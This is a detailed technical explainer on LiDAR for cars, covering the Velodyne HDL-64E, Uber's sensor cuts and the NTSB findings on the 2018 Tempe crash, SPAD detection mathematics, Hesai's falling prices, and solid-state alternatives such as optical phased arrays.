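The HDL-64E was also not built for every climate. Its 2011 manual rates it for temperatures between −10 and 50 °C. Velodyne's *HDL-64E High Definition Lidar Sensor* (2018) lists a higher upper limit of 60 °C but the same lower limit, and winter nights in much of Europe and North America are colder than −10 °C.

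The sensor was expensive, and its range was also short. Velodyne listed a range of 120 m for cars and foliage that reflect about 80% of the light, but only 50 m for asphalt that reflects 10%. The beam strikes asphalt at a shallow angle, so an equally dark upright object would be detectable from further away. Still, 50 m is only about half the distance a car needs to stop from 120 km/h on a dry road. In 2017, developers hoped for reliable detection at up to 200 m.

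Vibration resistance and lifetime are harder to judge from a data sheet. Velodyne rated the HDL-64E against a general vibration test from a US military standard and said it could withstand normal automotive forces, but the specifications give no working life. For example, a private car that covers 15,000 km a year for 15 years, at an average of 40 km/h, runs for about 5,600 hours. If its LiDAR turns ten times a second, the bearing and rotary coupling have to survive about 200 million turns, and the 64 glued lasers have to stay aligned throughout. A taxi that works 16 hours a day reaches the same number of hours in about a year.

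Hall predicted in the patent that "flash" LiDARs, which light up a whole scene at once and have no moving parts, would some day replace mechanical scanners. In 2007, they were still too complicated to manufacture in quantity.

Companies developing driverless taxis could afford more expensive sensors than carmakers could, because fares earned throughout the day can cover the higher price. But $80,000 per sensor was still a lot for a large fleet. Tesla avoided the expense by not using LiDAR, Waymo designed its own sensors, and Uber reduced the number of LiDAR sensors on each car.

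### Waymo's own sensors

In January 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a top-of-the-range LiDAR had cost more than $75,000 a few years earlier and that Waymo had cut this by more than 90%. That implies a cost of around $7,500 per unit. A car needed several LiDARs of different kinds (each Waymo vehicle carried six by March 2018), so this figure is a poor guide to the cost of a complete set.

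Waymo's later announcements give more detail about hardware than about cost. In August 2024, Waymo presented its sixth-generation system, with 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, at a "significantly reduced cost". In February 2026, as it prepared to run the system without a human driver, Waymo added that the system had fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth generation. If the sixth generation still had 13 cameras, the fifth must have had at least 27.

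Waymo could remove cameras because the new ones have sharper, 17-megapixel image sensors, so fewer of them can cover the car's surroundings in the same detail. Waymo also moved more of the processing onto chips it designed, which replaced several separate components.

Waymo designed custom chips and optics for its LiDARs, but it also credited their lower cost to the large fall in LiDAR prices over the previous five years, as affordable LiDAR spread to ordinary consumer cars. So even a developer that designs its own sensors benefited from the mass market that Velodyne had been waiting for. Waymo expects further savings from volume, and is expanding its factory near Phoenix towards a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Neither announcement gives a price, so it is impossible to tell how much of the saving came from cheaper LiDARs and how much from fitting fewer sensors.

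### Uber's single LiDAR

Uber made a much deeper cut. In 2016 it decided to replace its Ford Fusion test cars with Volvo SUVs and use fewer LiDARs on each car, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Star's *Uber's use of fewer safety sensors prompts questions after Arizona crash*. The Fusion had seven LiDARs and the Volvo had one, while General Motors was using five at the time, according to the longer version in Insurance Journal, *Uber Cut Back on Safety Sensors on Volvo Involved in Fatal Accidents*.

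Cost may have played a part, but Reuters reported other reasons. A former employee said Uber had concluded that it "overdid it" with the sensors on the Fusion. When the company showed the Volvo in public in 2016, staff pointed out how sleek it looked with only a small mount on the roof.

The remaining LiDAR, made by Velodyne, could not detect the ground close to the car. The lowest beam of an HDL-64E, for example, points about 25° downwards, so from a height of 2 m it reaches the road more than 4 m away. The Volvo was taller than the Fusion, which made the problem worse. Velodyne confirmed that a single rooftop unit left a blind zone of roughly 3 m around the vehicle. Marta Hall, then its president, told Reuters that a car also needs LiDARs on its sides to avoid pedestrians, especially at night.

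Uber relied more on radar to cover the gap, but this did not always work. A former employee described a test run in late 2016 in which the Volvo failed to detect a delivery lorry's tailgate lift sticking out into the street and nearly hit it at 35 mph (56 km/h).

### What the car detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a supervising operator behind the wheel. Besides the LiDAR, it had eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The table follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with approximate distances calculated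 from the recorded speeds.

| Time before impact | Distance to impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle (by radar) | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Unknown object (by LiDAR from here on) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 75 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 75 to 50 m | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
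| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The LiDAR detected Herzberg at about 100 m, near the limit of its range. In the video from the car's forward camera, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The street was lit, and investigators who went there at the same hour could see considerably better than the video suggests, but the LiDAR had clearly worked in the dark.

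The software then failed to predict Herzberg's path. It based its predictions on how objects of each type usually move and on where the object had already been, but it discarded those earlier positions whenever the classification changed. As she crossed the road, it therefore kept treating her as an object that had just appeared. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane, so it didn't predict that she would enter the car's path until she was almost in front of it.

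The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted the danger without the right label, since the LiDAR had been measuring her position for several seconds and a line through those positions would have led into the car's lane. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its classification changes.

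### Why the car did not brake

When Herzberg was 1.5 seconds away and partly in the lane, the software planned to steer around her to the right. Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the way and it was too late to steer. The system detected an emergency only then. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³.

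Uber was worried about false alarms causing the car to brake violently. In an emergency, the system therefore held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and it gave the operator no warning during that time. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

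Even without the one-second wait, the car would have hit her at just over 30 mph (about 50 km/h) if the system had kept to its own braking limits. Only 1.2 seconds were left, and at 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². The car could have stopped gently if it had started braking a few seconds earlier.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which used a camera and radar but no LiDAR. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

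The NTSB found that the operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she kept her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up only about 1 second before it. Fortune (2019) adds that she was watching a video, and that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failing to guard against the inattention that sets in when a machine does most of the driving.

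### Would the other six LiDARs have helped?

The blind zone that Reuters described probably made little difference, because at 39 mph the car crossed the last 3 m in less than 0.2 seconds, and by then the LiDAR had been tracking Herzberg for five seconds. According to Uber's diagram of the Fusion, the extra LiDARs at the front, rear and sides were meant to detect obstacles close to the car and small ones in blind spots, so they would have added little at 100 m.

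In a more direct test, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software, from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version recognised a pedestrian at about 88 m, predicted that she would cross in front of the car, and would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact, when the car was still over 75 m away. The car could have stopped by braking at 3 m/s², less than half the system's limit.

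The data came from the same single LiDAR, so the original hardware had collected enough information to prevent the crash. Because Uber ran the test itself and knew in advance what the software had to find, the result is poor evidence of how the new version would respond to other pedestrians. It is much better evidence that the missing LiDARs did not cause Herzberg's death.

More LiDARs could still have had an indirect effect on the crash, because Uber had delayed emergency braking for fear of false alarms. A second view of each object might have made those alarms rarer. However, Uber removed the delay after the crash and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). The investigators did not list the number of LiDARs among the causes. The blind zone was a hazard in other situations, such as when a child stood beside a car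 that was about to pull away.

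## How did putting the electronics on chips bring the price down?

Most LiDARs that carmakers buy today still time a laser pulse, as the HDL-64E did, and most long-range units still have a moving mirror. But factories now make the lasers, detectors and timing circuits as arrays on chips, instead of mounting and aligning them one pair at a time. By 2026 a forward-facing unit cost around 1,000 yuan (about $150).

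### From a laser pulse to a distance

The light comes from VCSELs (vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers). Older laser diodes emit light from their edge, so a factory has to cut each one out and mount it on its side. A VCSEL shines up from the surface of the chip, so a factory can make hundreds side by side in a single process.

VCSELs used to be too weak for long-range work. The *2025 Annual Report* of Hesai, a Shanghai manufacturer, says the company's high-power version made them usable at long range. Hesai's AT128, which went into volume production in 2022, has 128 channels that its chips can fire separately. It scans vertically without moving parts, by firing lasers at different heights in turn, and horizontally with a rotating mirror.

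In the newest designs, single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs) detect the echo. A SPAD is a silicon diode held at such a high voltage that a single photon can set off an avalanche of current. Its output shows only whether it fired, so ten photons that arrive together look the same as one. To estimate brightness, designers group several SPADs into one pixel and count how many fire. A time-to-digital converter, which works like a very fast stopwatch, records the time of each detection.

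Daylight sets off SPADs too, so a detection after one pulse is weak evidence of an echo. The sensor therefore fires many pulses and sorts the detections by delay into a histogram of narrow time bins. Daylight photons arrive at random and spread evenly across the bins. Photons from the echo arrive after the same delay each time and pile up in the same few bins.

### A histogram in daylight

Take a short-range unit that lights the whole scene at once and measures up to 30 m. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to travel 30 m and back, so with bins one nanosecond wide the histogram has 200 bins, each covering 15 cm of distance. The unit fires 1,000 pulses. Daylight causes an average of 0.05 detections per bin per pulse, which adds up to about 50 in every bin. An object about 24 m away adds another 50 to the bin that matches its distance, and fewer to the neighbouring bins because the pulse lasts longer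 than one nanosecond. Part of the histogram might look like this:

| Delay | Distance | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| 157–158 ns | 23.55–23.70 m | 47 |
| 158–159 ns | 23.70–23.85 m | 61 |
| 159–160 ns | 23.85–24.00 m | 79 |
| 160–161 ns | 24.00–24.15 m | 104 |
| 161–162 ns | 24.15–24.30 m | 85 |
| 162–163 ns | 24.30–24.45 m | 55 |
| 163–164 ns | 24.45–24.60 m | 44 |

The highest bin is a candidate for the object, but the chip has to decide whether the peak is real. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An on-chip Pixel Processing Approach with 2.4µs latency for Asynchronous Read-out*, accept a peak only if it exceeds

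threshold = NB + α√(NB)

where N is the number of pulses, B is the average number of background detections per bin per pulse, and α sets how cautious the sensor is. Here NB is 50. Random counts with an average of 50 typically vary by √50, or about 7.

If α is 3, the threshold is 71, and daylight alone would create at least one false peak in about a third of histograms. If α is 5, the threshold rises to 85, and false peaks appear in only about one histogram in 2,000. The real peak of 104 is still above the threshold. But an object that averages 100 detections would by chance produce too few about 7% of the time, and the sensor would miss it.

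Hesai's short-range FTX produces 492,000 points per second, so with one false peak in 2,000 it could report more than 200 false points every second in empty surroundings. Sensors and driving software need further filters, such as checking whether neighbouring points are consistent.

Once the chip has accepted a peak, it can measure distance more finely than the width of a bin. Subtracting the background of 50 from the three highest bins leaves counts of 29, 54 and 35. Averaging the bins' delays, weighted by these counts, gives 160.55 nanoseconds, or a distance of 24.08 m. Wu and colleagues calculate that the best possible precision for a single SPAD is about half a bin divided by the square root of the number of pulses. Here that would be 2.5 mm, but only if the echo has the ideal strength.

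More pulses help because the signal grows in proportion to the number of pulses, while the random variation in the background grows only with the square root of that number. With 250 pulses instead of 1,000, the right bin would average 25 detections, below the threshold of 30, so the sensor would usually miss the object.

A long-range unit cannot fire 1,000 pulses in each direction. If it scans 120° ten times per second in columns 0.1° apart, it has at most 83 microseconds for each column. Waiting for echoes from 250 m takes 1.67 microseconds per pulse, so the unit can fire at most 50 pulses per column. The mirror makes up for this by concentrating the laser's power on one narrow strip at a time. Without a mirror, the unit has to steer the beam in some other way or spread its light over the whole scene.

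A SPAD-SoC (system on a chip) puts the detectors and the circuits that build and read the histogram on one chip. Liu and colleagues describe how manufacturers stack two layers of silicon, with the SPADs on top and the processing underneath, so the circuits don't take up space that could collect light. The chip can send out one distance per direction instead of a full histogram. A sensor with the FTX's output and the example's 200 bins would send 492,000 distances per second instead of 98 million counts.

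### From hundreds of parts to a few chips

Hesai counts seven main electronic components in a LiDAR: lasers, detectors, laser drivers, amplifying circuits for the detectors, analogue-to-digital converters, signal processors and controllers. Its fourth generation of chips, launched in 2024, covers all seven and fits 512 channels on one circuit board. The company says that integrating the electronics in this way replaces hundreds or even thousands of separate parts with "a single or a few chips".

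"A few" seems to be a loose description. By the end of 2025, Hesai had delivered 185 million of its own chips and about 2.4 million LiDARs, or about 75 chips per LiDAR. The chip total may include every small laser chip.

The best evidence for the effect of the chips comes from two spinning Hesai LiDARs, the Pandar128 (2020) and the OT128 (2024). Both have 128 channels, a 360° view and a range of 200 m for a target that reflects 10% of the light, and both produce 3.45 million points per second. The OT128 uses the chip-based design of the AT128. It has 66% fewer parts, and its key production steps take almost 95% less time. A narrower field of view or a lower specification can't explain these savings, because the two sensors match on both. Hesai does not give the price of either model, and the cost may not have fallen as much as the production time.

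Chips also made it cheaper to add channels. In the HDL-64E, every extra laser-detector pair had added to the cost. On a chip, manufacturing fixes the lasers' positions relative to one another to within a tiny fraction of a millimetre, and does the same for the detectors. The assembler then aligns the laser array with the detector array, however many channels they contain. More channels still require a larger or denser chip, better lenses and more processing, but those costs grow much more slowly than the number of channels.

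The 64-channel Velodyne cost $1,250 per channel around 2015. 金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026), an article on a market study by the research firm Sigmaintell, gives the bulk price of a typical 128-channel unit as about 1,000 yuan, or a little over $1 per channel. That is about a thousandth of the Velodyne's price per channel, but the newer unit covers only part of the circle, so the comparison overstates the price drop.

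### Why 905 nanometres won on cost

Because silicon detectors work at 905 nanometres, manufacturers can make SPAD arrays for that wavelength in the same kind of factory as ordinary computer and camera chips. At 1,550 nanometres, they have to connect indium gallium arsenide detectors to silicon timing circuits. The Sigmaintell study identifies the mature, cheap silicon process as the main cost advantage of 905-nanometre units.

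Better silicon detectors have also reduced the range advantage that 1,550-nanometre units get from their higher permitted laser power. A sensor that can detect fainter echoes needs less laser power for the same range, so each new generation of chips can improve range without changing the laser's wavelength.

Hesai lists a range of 230 m on a target with 10% reflectivity for the ATX, its small VCSEL-based unit for ordinary cars, and up to 400 m for its high-end ETX. These are the manufacturer's own figures, but if the sensors achieve them on the road, few drivers will need the extra range of a 1,550-nanometre unit enough to pay for it.

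### Prices and volumes since 2020

Sigmaintell puts Hesai's average price at 82,000 yuan in 2020 and about 1,800 yuan in 2025, and Hesai's filings roughly support these figures. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports product revenue of 2,983 million yuan on 1.62 million LiDARs, or about 1,840 yuan each. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2023), filed for its US share listing, gives total revenue of 415.5 million yuan and about 4,200 LiDARs for 2020. At 82,000 yuan each, those LiDARs would have brought in 344 million yuan, leaving a plausible 71 million for Hesai's gas sensors and services.

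The unit prices and costs in the table are the company's total revenue and cost of sales divided by the number of LiDARs, so both are slightly overstated, most of all in 2020. The 2023 volume comes from Hesai (2024), and the latest row comes from Hesai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Period | LiDARs | Revenue per LiDAR | Cost per LiDAR | Gross margin |
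|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,200 | 99,000 yuan | 42,000 yuan | 57.5% |
| 2021 | 14,000 | 51,000 yuan | 24,000 yuan | 53.0% |
| 2022 | 80,400 | 15,000 yuan | 9,100 yuan | 39.2% |
| 2023 | 222,116 | 8,500 yuan | 5,500 yuan | 35.2% |
| 2024 | 501,889 | 4,100 yuan | 2,400 yuan | 42.6% |
| 2025 | 1,620,406 | 1,900 yuan | 1,100 yuan | 41.8% |
| First half of 2026 | 1,099,998 | 1,400 yuan | 850 yuan | 39.7% |

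Hesai earned 978 million yuan from about 729,700 LiDARs in the third quarter of 2026, according to *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026). That is 1,340 yuan ($200) each, the top of the price range that carmakers told Velodyne they wanted to pay around 2015.

Sigmaintell counts about 3.8 million LiDARs installed in cars worldwide in 2025 and more than 3.3 million in the first half of 2026, or about 18,000 a day. At the 2026 rate, more LiDARs are installed in two days than Velodyne had shipped in total by March 2019.

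Growth has still fallen short of some expectations. Hesai forecast in its annual report that it would ship 3 to 3.5 million LiDARs in 2026. It had shipped 1.83 million after nine months, so to reach the bottom of that range it would have to ship 60% more in the fourth quarter than in the third. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fan, said in November that the car market had been weaker than expected and that several carmakers, including some of Hesai's customers, had cut their sales targets for the year.

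### How much of the fall came from chips?

Hesai's average price fell by more than the price of any one kind of LiDAR, because its sales shifted to a different product. In 2020 it sold mainly spinning units with a 360° view to developers of driverless cars. In 2022 about 62,000 of the 80,400 LiDARs it sold were AT128s, which face forwards and have a 120° view. The average fell most steeply that year, from 51,000 to 15,000 yuan.

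In 2026, BYD executive Luo Zhongliang gave a better like-for-like comparison, telling an industry conference that the price of a LiDAR had dropped from about $1,500 five years earlier to about 1,000 yuan (江瀚视野, 2026, *比亚迪：千元级激光雷达具备普及条件，智驾标配时代要来了？*). BYD makes cars, so he presumably meant units for ordinary cars. These round figures imply a tenfold drop, while Hesai's average price fell about 45-fold between 2020 and 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from the switch to simpler units.

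Changes in product mix account for less of the fall in price after 2023. Driver-assistance units made up 88% of Hesai's shipments in 2023 and 85% in 2025, yet revenue per LiDAR fell by more than three quarters over that period.

Lower profit margins due to competition explain only a small part of the fall in Hesai's prices. If Hesai had kept its 2020 gross margin of 57.5%, its 2025 costs would have meant revenue of about 2,600 yuan per LiDAR, rather than the actual 1,900. Its margin rose between 2023 and 2025, so costs were falling faster than prices.

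Its rival RoboSense was under more pressure, and in 2022 it sold its products for less than they cost to make. RoboSense's *2023 Annual Report* gives a gross margin of −7.4% for that year and 8.4% for 2023. So for a time, some LiDAR prices were low because investors were covering the losses.

The effects of volume and chips are the hardest to separate, because a custom chip costs a lot to design but little to reproduce. Hesai spent 856 million yuan on research and development in 2024 and 797 million in 2025. That came to about 1,700 yuan per LiDAR sold in 2024 and 490 in 2025, a drop of some 1,200 yuan through volume alone. At Hesai's 2020 volume, the 2025 budget would have come to 190,000 yuan per LiDAR. Chips made low prices possible, but the cost of designing them would have kept prices high without orders for hundreds of thousands of units.

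The comparison between the Pandar128 and the OT128 suggests that chips also reduce costs directly, through fewer parts and less labour. Hesai also reports that by 2023 the laser and detector electronics for a single channel cost less than a twentieth of the 2016 price. But volume also rose sharply over that period, and it isn't clear whether the 2016 price included a supplier's profit.

Industry insiders disagree about whether the price war is over. In *激光雷达战火为何烧向自研芯片？*, a July 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, the investor Zhang Xianglei says he expects carmakers to keep pushing prices down for at least three years. Yang Xinlin, who works in the LiDAR industry, says that companies have competed mainly on performance since the second half of 2025. Hesai's figures so far fit Zhang's view better. Its product revenue per LiDAR fell by 37% between the first halves of 2025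 and 2026, though partly because a larger share of the units it sold were for robots.

Prices could fall further. In the article's example, a LiDAR costs 800 yuan to make, and a leading manufacturer would sell it for over 1,000 yuan, partly to pay for its large research team. A camera-module company that bought the chips and only assembled the sensor might add a fee of 50 yuan to the cost.

### What a full set costs

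The ATX covers 120° horizontally, so a single forward-facing unit cannot replace a spinning LiDAR on the roof, and the car needs other sensors for its sides and rear. Hesai says that cars with driver assistance typically carry one LiDAR, while cars that can drive themselves under limited conditions carry three to six.

The table compares these sets with Velodyne units at prices from around 2015. Hesai does not publish prices for each model, so the sets of three and six use its average price of $200 from the third quarter of 2026.

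| Set | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One forward-facing unit, 2026 | $150 |
| Three units, 2026 | $600 |
| Six units, 2026 | $1,200 |
| One HDL-64E, about 2015 | $80,000 |
| One HDL-64E and five VLP-16s, about 2015 | $120,000 |

The price difference between a single forward-facing unit and the HDL-64E is more than 500-fold. Comparing six sensors with six gives a 100-fold difference, which is a fairer measure of how far the cost of sensing all around a car has fallen. The modern set would also detect dark objects from much further away, at least in front of the car.

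The $1,200 figure is a rough estimate. A car with several LiDARs would probably combine one or two expensive long-range units with cheaper ones for its blind spots. The estimate also leaves out wiring, cleaning equipment and the computer that processes the data.

Covering 360° is also easier at short range than at long range. Two FTX units, each with a 180° horizontal view, could cover both sides of a car, with their views meeting at the rear, but they detect dark targets only up to 30 m away. A vehicle travelling 40 km/h faster than the car would close a 30 m gap in 2.7 seconds, leaving little time to call off a lane change. A driverless taxi needs longer range in more directions. Spinning LiDARs are still used on such vehicles, and Hesai notes that taxi operators care less about price than carmakers do.

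### More than a thousand channels, and colour

In 2026 manufacturers used the falling cost per channel to offer more detail as well as lower prices. Huawei sold a LiDAR with 896 channels. In April RoboSense announced a chip platform that supports up to 2,160, and Hesai's annual report lists up to 1,440 for its AT series and 2,160 for its ET series. Some buyers paid for the extra channels. From January to April, more than 80% of buyers of the Zeekr 9X, a large Chinese SUV, chose the top version, which has a 520-channel LiDAR from RoboSense.

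The finest resolution Hesai lists for its AT series is 0.05° horizontally and 0.0125° vertically. At 250 m, points would be 22 cm apart horizontally and 5 cm apart vertically. A tyre lying on the road would return about eleven points instead of three, if the echoes were strong enough to detect.

The AT series produces up to 34 million points per second. To reach that rate at a range of 250 m, the unit would have to measure 57 directions at once even with a single pulse per point, and 570 with ten pulses per point. Building such a unit from separately mounted lasers would be impractical.

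Channel counts can still be misleading. Hesai's table lists up to 2,160 channels for the ET series but at most 5.6 million points per second. At ten scans per second, that is only about 260 points per channel, but the listed horizontal resolution of 0.05° needs 2,400. The channel count and point rate probably belong to different versions of the product, and a buyer would need to know which version each describes.

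RoboSense's platform includes two SPAD-SoCs, Phoenix and Peacock, both due to enter mass production in 2026. Phoenix has a long, narrow detector array for high-resolution LiDARs that detect objects far ahead. Peacock has a broad array for robots and for short-range units that cover a car's blind spots.

Hesai's new chip, Picasso, measures colour as well as distance. Combining a camera image with a point cloud is difficult because the camera and the LiDAR record the scene from slightly different positions and at slightly different times. If one chip measures both colour and distance through the same lens, every point comes with its matching colour. The car could then tell from the point cloud whether a traffic light is red, which the Stanford and Google cars needed a separate camera to do.

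A colour LiDAR cannot yet replace that camera. Yang says chips that measure both colour and depth have a resolution of about one megapixel or less, whereas ordinary car cameras start at around eight. Yang thinks these chips need at least four megapixels before customers will value the colour.

The ETX with the Picasso chip supports up to 4,320 lines, according to 雷峰网. Hesai's interim results described the chip as ready for production, while customers were still testing the complete sensor. By November, the ET series as a whole had orders for more than a million units from five carmakers, according to Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

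## Can a LiDAR with no moving parts see far enough for motorway driving?

Most long-range LiDARs on sale in 2026 still steer their beams with a moving mirror. Manufacturers also sell units with no moving parts, but for short distances. A motorway sensor has to detect dark objects some 250 m away, across a wide view and in fine detail, and every alternative to the mirror has difficulty meeting at least one of these requirements.

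A flash LiDAR lights the whole scene with every pulse. Other designs light the scene one zone at a time, steer a beam with an optical phased array, or send light to one emitter after another behind a lens (a focal plane array).

### Lighting the whole scene at once

A flash LiDAR works much like a camera with a flash. Each pulse lights the whole field of view, and each pixel of a SPAD array times the echo from one direction. The unit measures every direction at once, so the car's movement doesn't distort the point cloud.

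The drawback is that each direction gets only a small share of each pulse's light. A mirror-steered unit might scan 120° in 1,200 columns, ten times per second, and fire 50 pulses into each column. A flash unit with the same laser would spread each pulse over all 1,200 columns. But if it also fires 60,000 pulses per scan, all of them reach every direction, so each direction gets as much laser light over the whole scan as it would from the mirror-steered unit.

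But each pixel also collects 1,200 times as much daylight, because it has to measure light after all 60,000 pulses. The random variation in the daylight count grows with the square root of the count, so an echo has to be about 35 times as strong to stand out. Echoes weaken with the square of the distance, so the range falls by a factor of √35, or about 5.9. A unit that reached 250 m with a mirror would reach only 42 m as a flash LiDAR in bright sunlight, though it would lose less range at night. For comparison, Hesai lists a range of 30 m on dark targets for its solid-state FTX.

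To get back to 250 m, the flash unit would need either 35 times the average laser power or the same average power concentrated into 50 pulses per scan, each 1,200 times as strong. Accuracy is less of a problem. *A universal 3D imaging sensor on a silicon photonics platform* (Rogers, Piggott and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best flash LiDARs of the time were accurate to several centimetres at distances beyond 50 m, which is good enough for deciding whether to brake.

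### Lighting one zone at a time

VCSELs make a compromise possible because a chip can hold many groups of these lasers, each aimed at a different zone of the scene, and fire the groups in turn. Hesai's AT128 already does this vertically and uses a mirror only for the horizontal sweep. A solid-state unit has no moving mirror, so it has to switch zones in both directions.

Each zone gets the full laser power for a fraction of the scan, so its pixels collect less daylight for the same amount of laser light. By the same reasoning as before, range grows with the fourth root of the number of zones:

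| Zones | Range in bright sunlight |
|---|---|
| 1 (flash) | 42 m |
| 16 | 85 m |
| 256 | 170 m |
| 1,200 | 250 m |

The first few zones add a lot of range, but the last stretch requires many more lasers. With 256 zones, the chip needs 256 groups of lasers. Each group must be strong enough to supply the unit's full optical power on its own, even though it is off more than 99% of the time.

The detector also has to be much larger. A mirror can sweep a single column of 500 pixels across the scene. Without a mirror, the detector needs a separate pixel for each direction, which means 1.2 million pixels for a view of 120° by 25° at a resolution of 0.05°.

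### Steering a beam with a phased array

An optical phased array avoids spreading the light by forming a narrow beam and steering it electronically. The chip splits laser light between a row of tiny emitters and delays it slightly more at each one. The waves from all the emitters then line up in one direction. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A 4096-element 3D-integrated Si-SiN optical phased array*, give the angle as

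sin θ = ΔΦ·λ / (2πd)

where θ is the angle from straight ahead, ΔΦ the step in phase from one emitter to the next, λ the wavelength and d the spacing between emitters. Changing ΔΦ moves the beam.

Phase repeats after every full cycle, so a step of ΔΦ has exactly the same effect as a step of ΔΦ + 2π. The waves therefore also line up at other angles θ′:

sin θ′ = sin θ ± mλ/d

where m is any whole number that leaves the right-hand side between −1 and 1. These duplicate beams are called grating lobes. With emitters 2 micrometres apart and a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, a beam that points straight ahead has duplicates 51° to either side. An echo from a van parked at that angle would look like an echo from something directly in front of the car.

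As the main beam moves to the right, a duplicate comes in from the left. The usable view ends where the two are equally far from the centre, at sin θ = λ/(2d). This gives the following limits at 1,550 nanometres:

| Spacing between emitters | Usable view |
|---|---|
| 16 micrometres | 5.6° |
| 2 micrometres | 46° |
| 1.5 micrometres | 62° |
| 0.9 micrometres | 119° |
| 0.775 micrometres (half a wavelength) | 180° |

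Real devices match the formula. Wang and colleagues report a 45° view with emitters 2 micrometres apart, and Analog Photonics gives 60° for 1.5 micrometres in its IEEE Spectrum article. A forward-facing car sensor with a 120° view needs emitters about 0.9 micrometres apart, and removing duplicate beams at every angle requires a spacing of half a wavelength.

Designers can also leave the duplicate beams in place and try to ignore their echoes. *Verniered Optical Phased Arrays for Grating Lobe Suppression and Extended FOV* (2020) describes separate sending and receiving arrays with slightly different spacings, so that their duplicates point in different directions. The better of two versions weakens a small object's echo from a duplicate beam by 17.7 decibels, a factor of 59. This may not be enough on a road, because a reflective sign can be more than a thousand times as bright as plain white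 material, and its unwanted echo could still hide a dark object at the same distance.

### Emitters half a wavelength apart

When emitters are that close together, light leaks between them. The emitters, also called antennas, are long, thin strips of silicon with small corrugations that scatter light upwards. Some of the light travels just outside each strip and can cross into the next. In the textbook case of two strips that lose no light, the largest share that can cross is

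κ² / (κ² + δ²)

where κ is the strength of the coupling and δ is half the difference between the strips' propagation coefficients, which describe how quickly the light's phase advances along each one. If the strips are identical, δ is zero and all the light can cross. To keep leakage down to 1%, δ has to be about ten times κ.

Making neighbouring strips different is easy, but they still have to emit light in the same way. MIT EECS's *Photonics advance could enable compact, high-performance lidar sensors* describes how Henry Crawford-Eng, Jelena Notaros and their colleagues solved this problem in May 2026 by designing three antennas with different widths and corrugations. All three emit the same amount of light, at the same angle for a given wavelength, and their angles change together as the beam moves. In the experiment, leakage fell from about 100% to about 1%.

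The team then built an array with half-wavelength spacing and steered a single beam across a wide view without producing duplicate beams. That removes a basic obstacle to wide-angle phased arrays. But the published results cover the antennas and the steering and include no distance measurements. The team has not shown a complete car sensor, so we don't know how far one with this design could see.

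Other groups have reached the same spacing in different ways. *Optical Phased Arrays on Photonic Integrated Circuit Platforms* describes an array whose strips bend from side to side to suppress leakage, which lets it steer across 120° without visible duplicates. Sharma, Straguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization of a programmable λ/2-pitch optical phased array*, accepted some leakage and adjusted the light at each antenna to compensate. Their beam covered 110° by 28° but contained, on average, only 34.5% of the emitted power.

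In *1000-Channel Integrated Optical Phased Array with 180° Field of View*, Liu, Meng and Hu (2025) at the Technical University of Denmark brought 1,000 strips of alternating widths together at half-wavelength spacing. The light leaves the chip through one shared grating instead of separate antennas. When the beam pointed straight ahead, it contained 72% of the emitted power. The edges of the 180° field of view are less useful, because the beam was about 20 times weaker at 80° than in the centre. At 85°, stray light in other directions was almost as bright as the beam.

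### Speed, height and power

A motorway sensor needs about 12 million measurements per second as well as wide steering. The Danish array changes phase by heating the silicon, and its designers expect each change to take 200 to 300 microseconds, which would allow about 4,000 beam positions per second. Wang and colleagues change the phase electrically and can move the beam in about 2 microseconds, or 500,000 times per second. Even at that speed, a motorway sensor would need at least 24 beams working in parallel.

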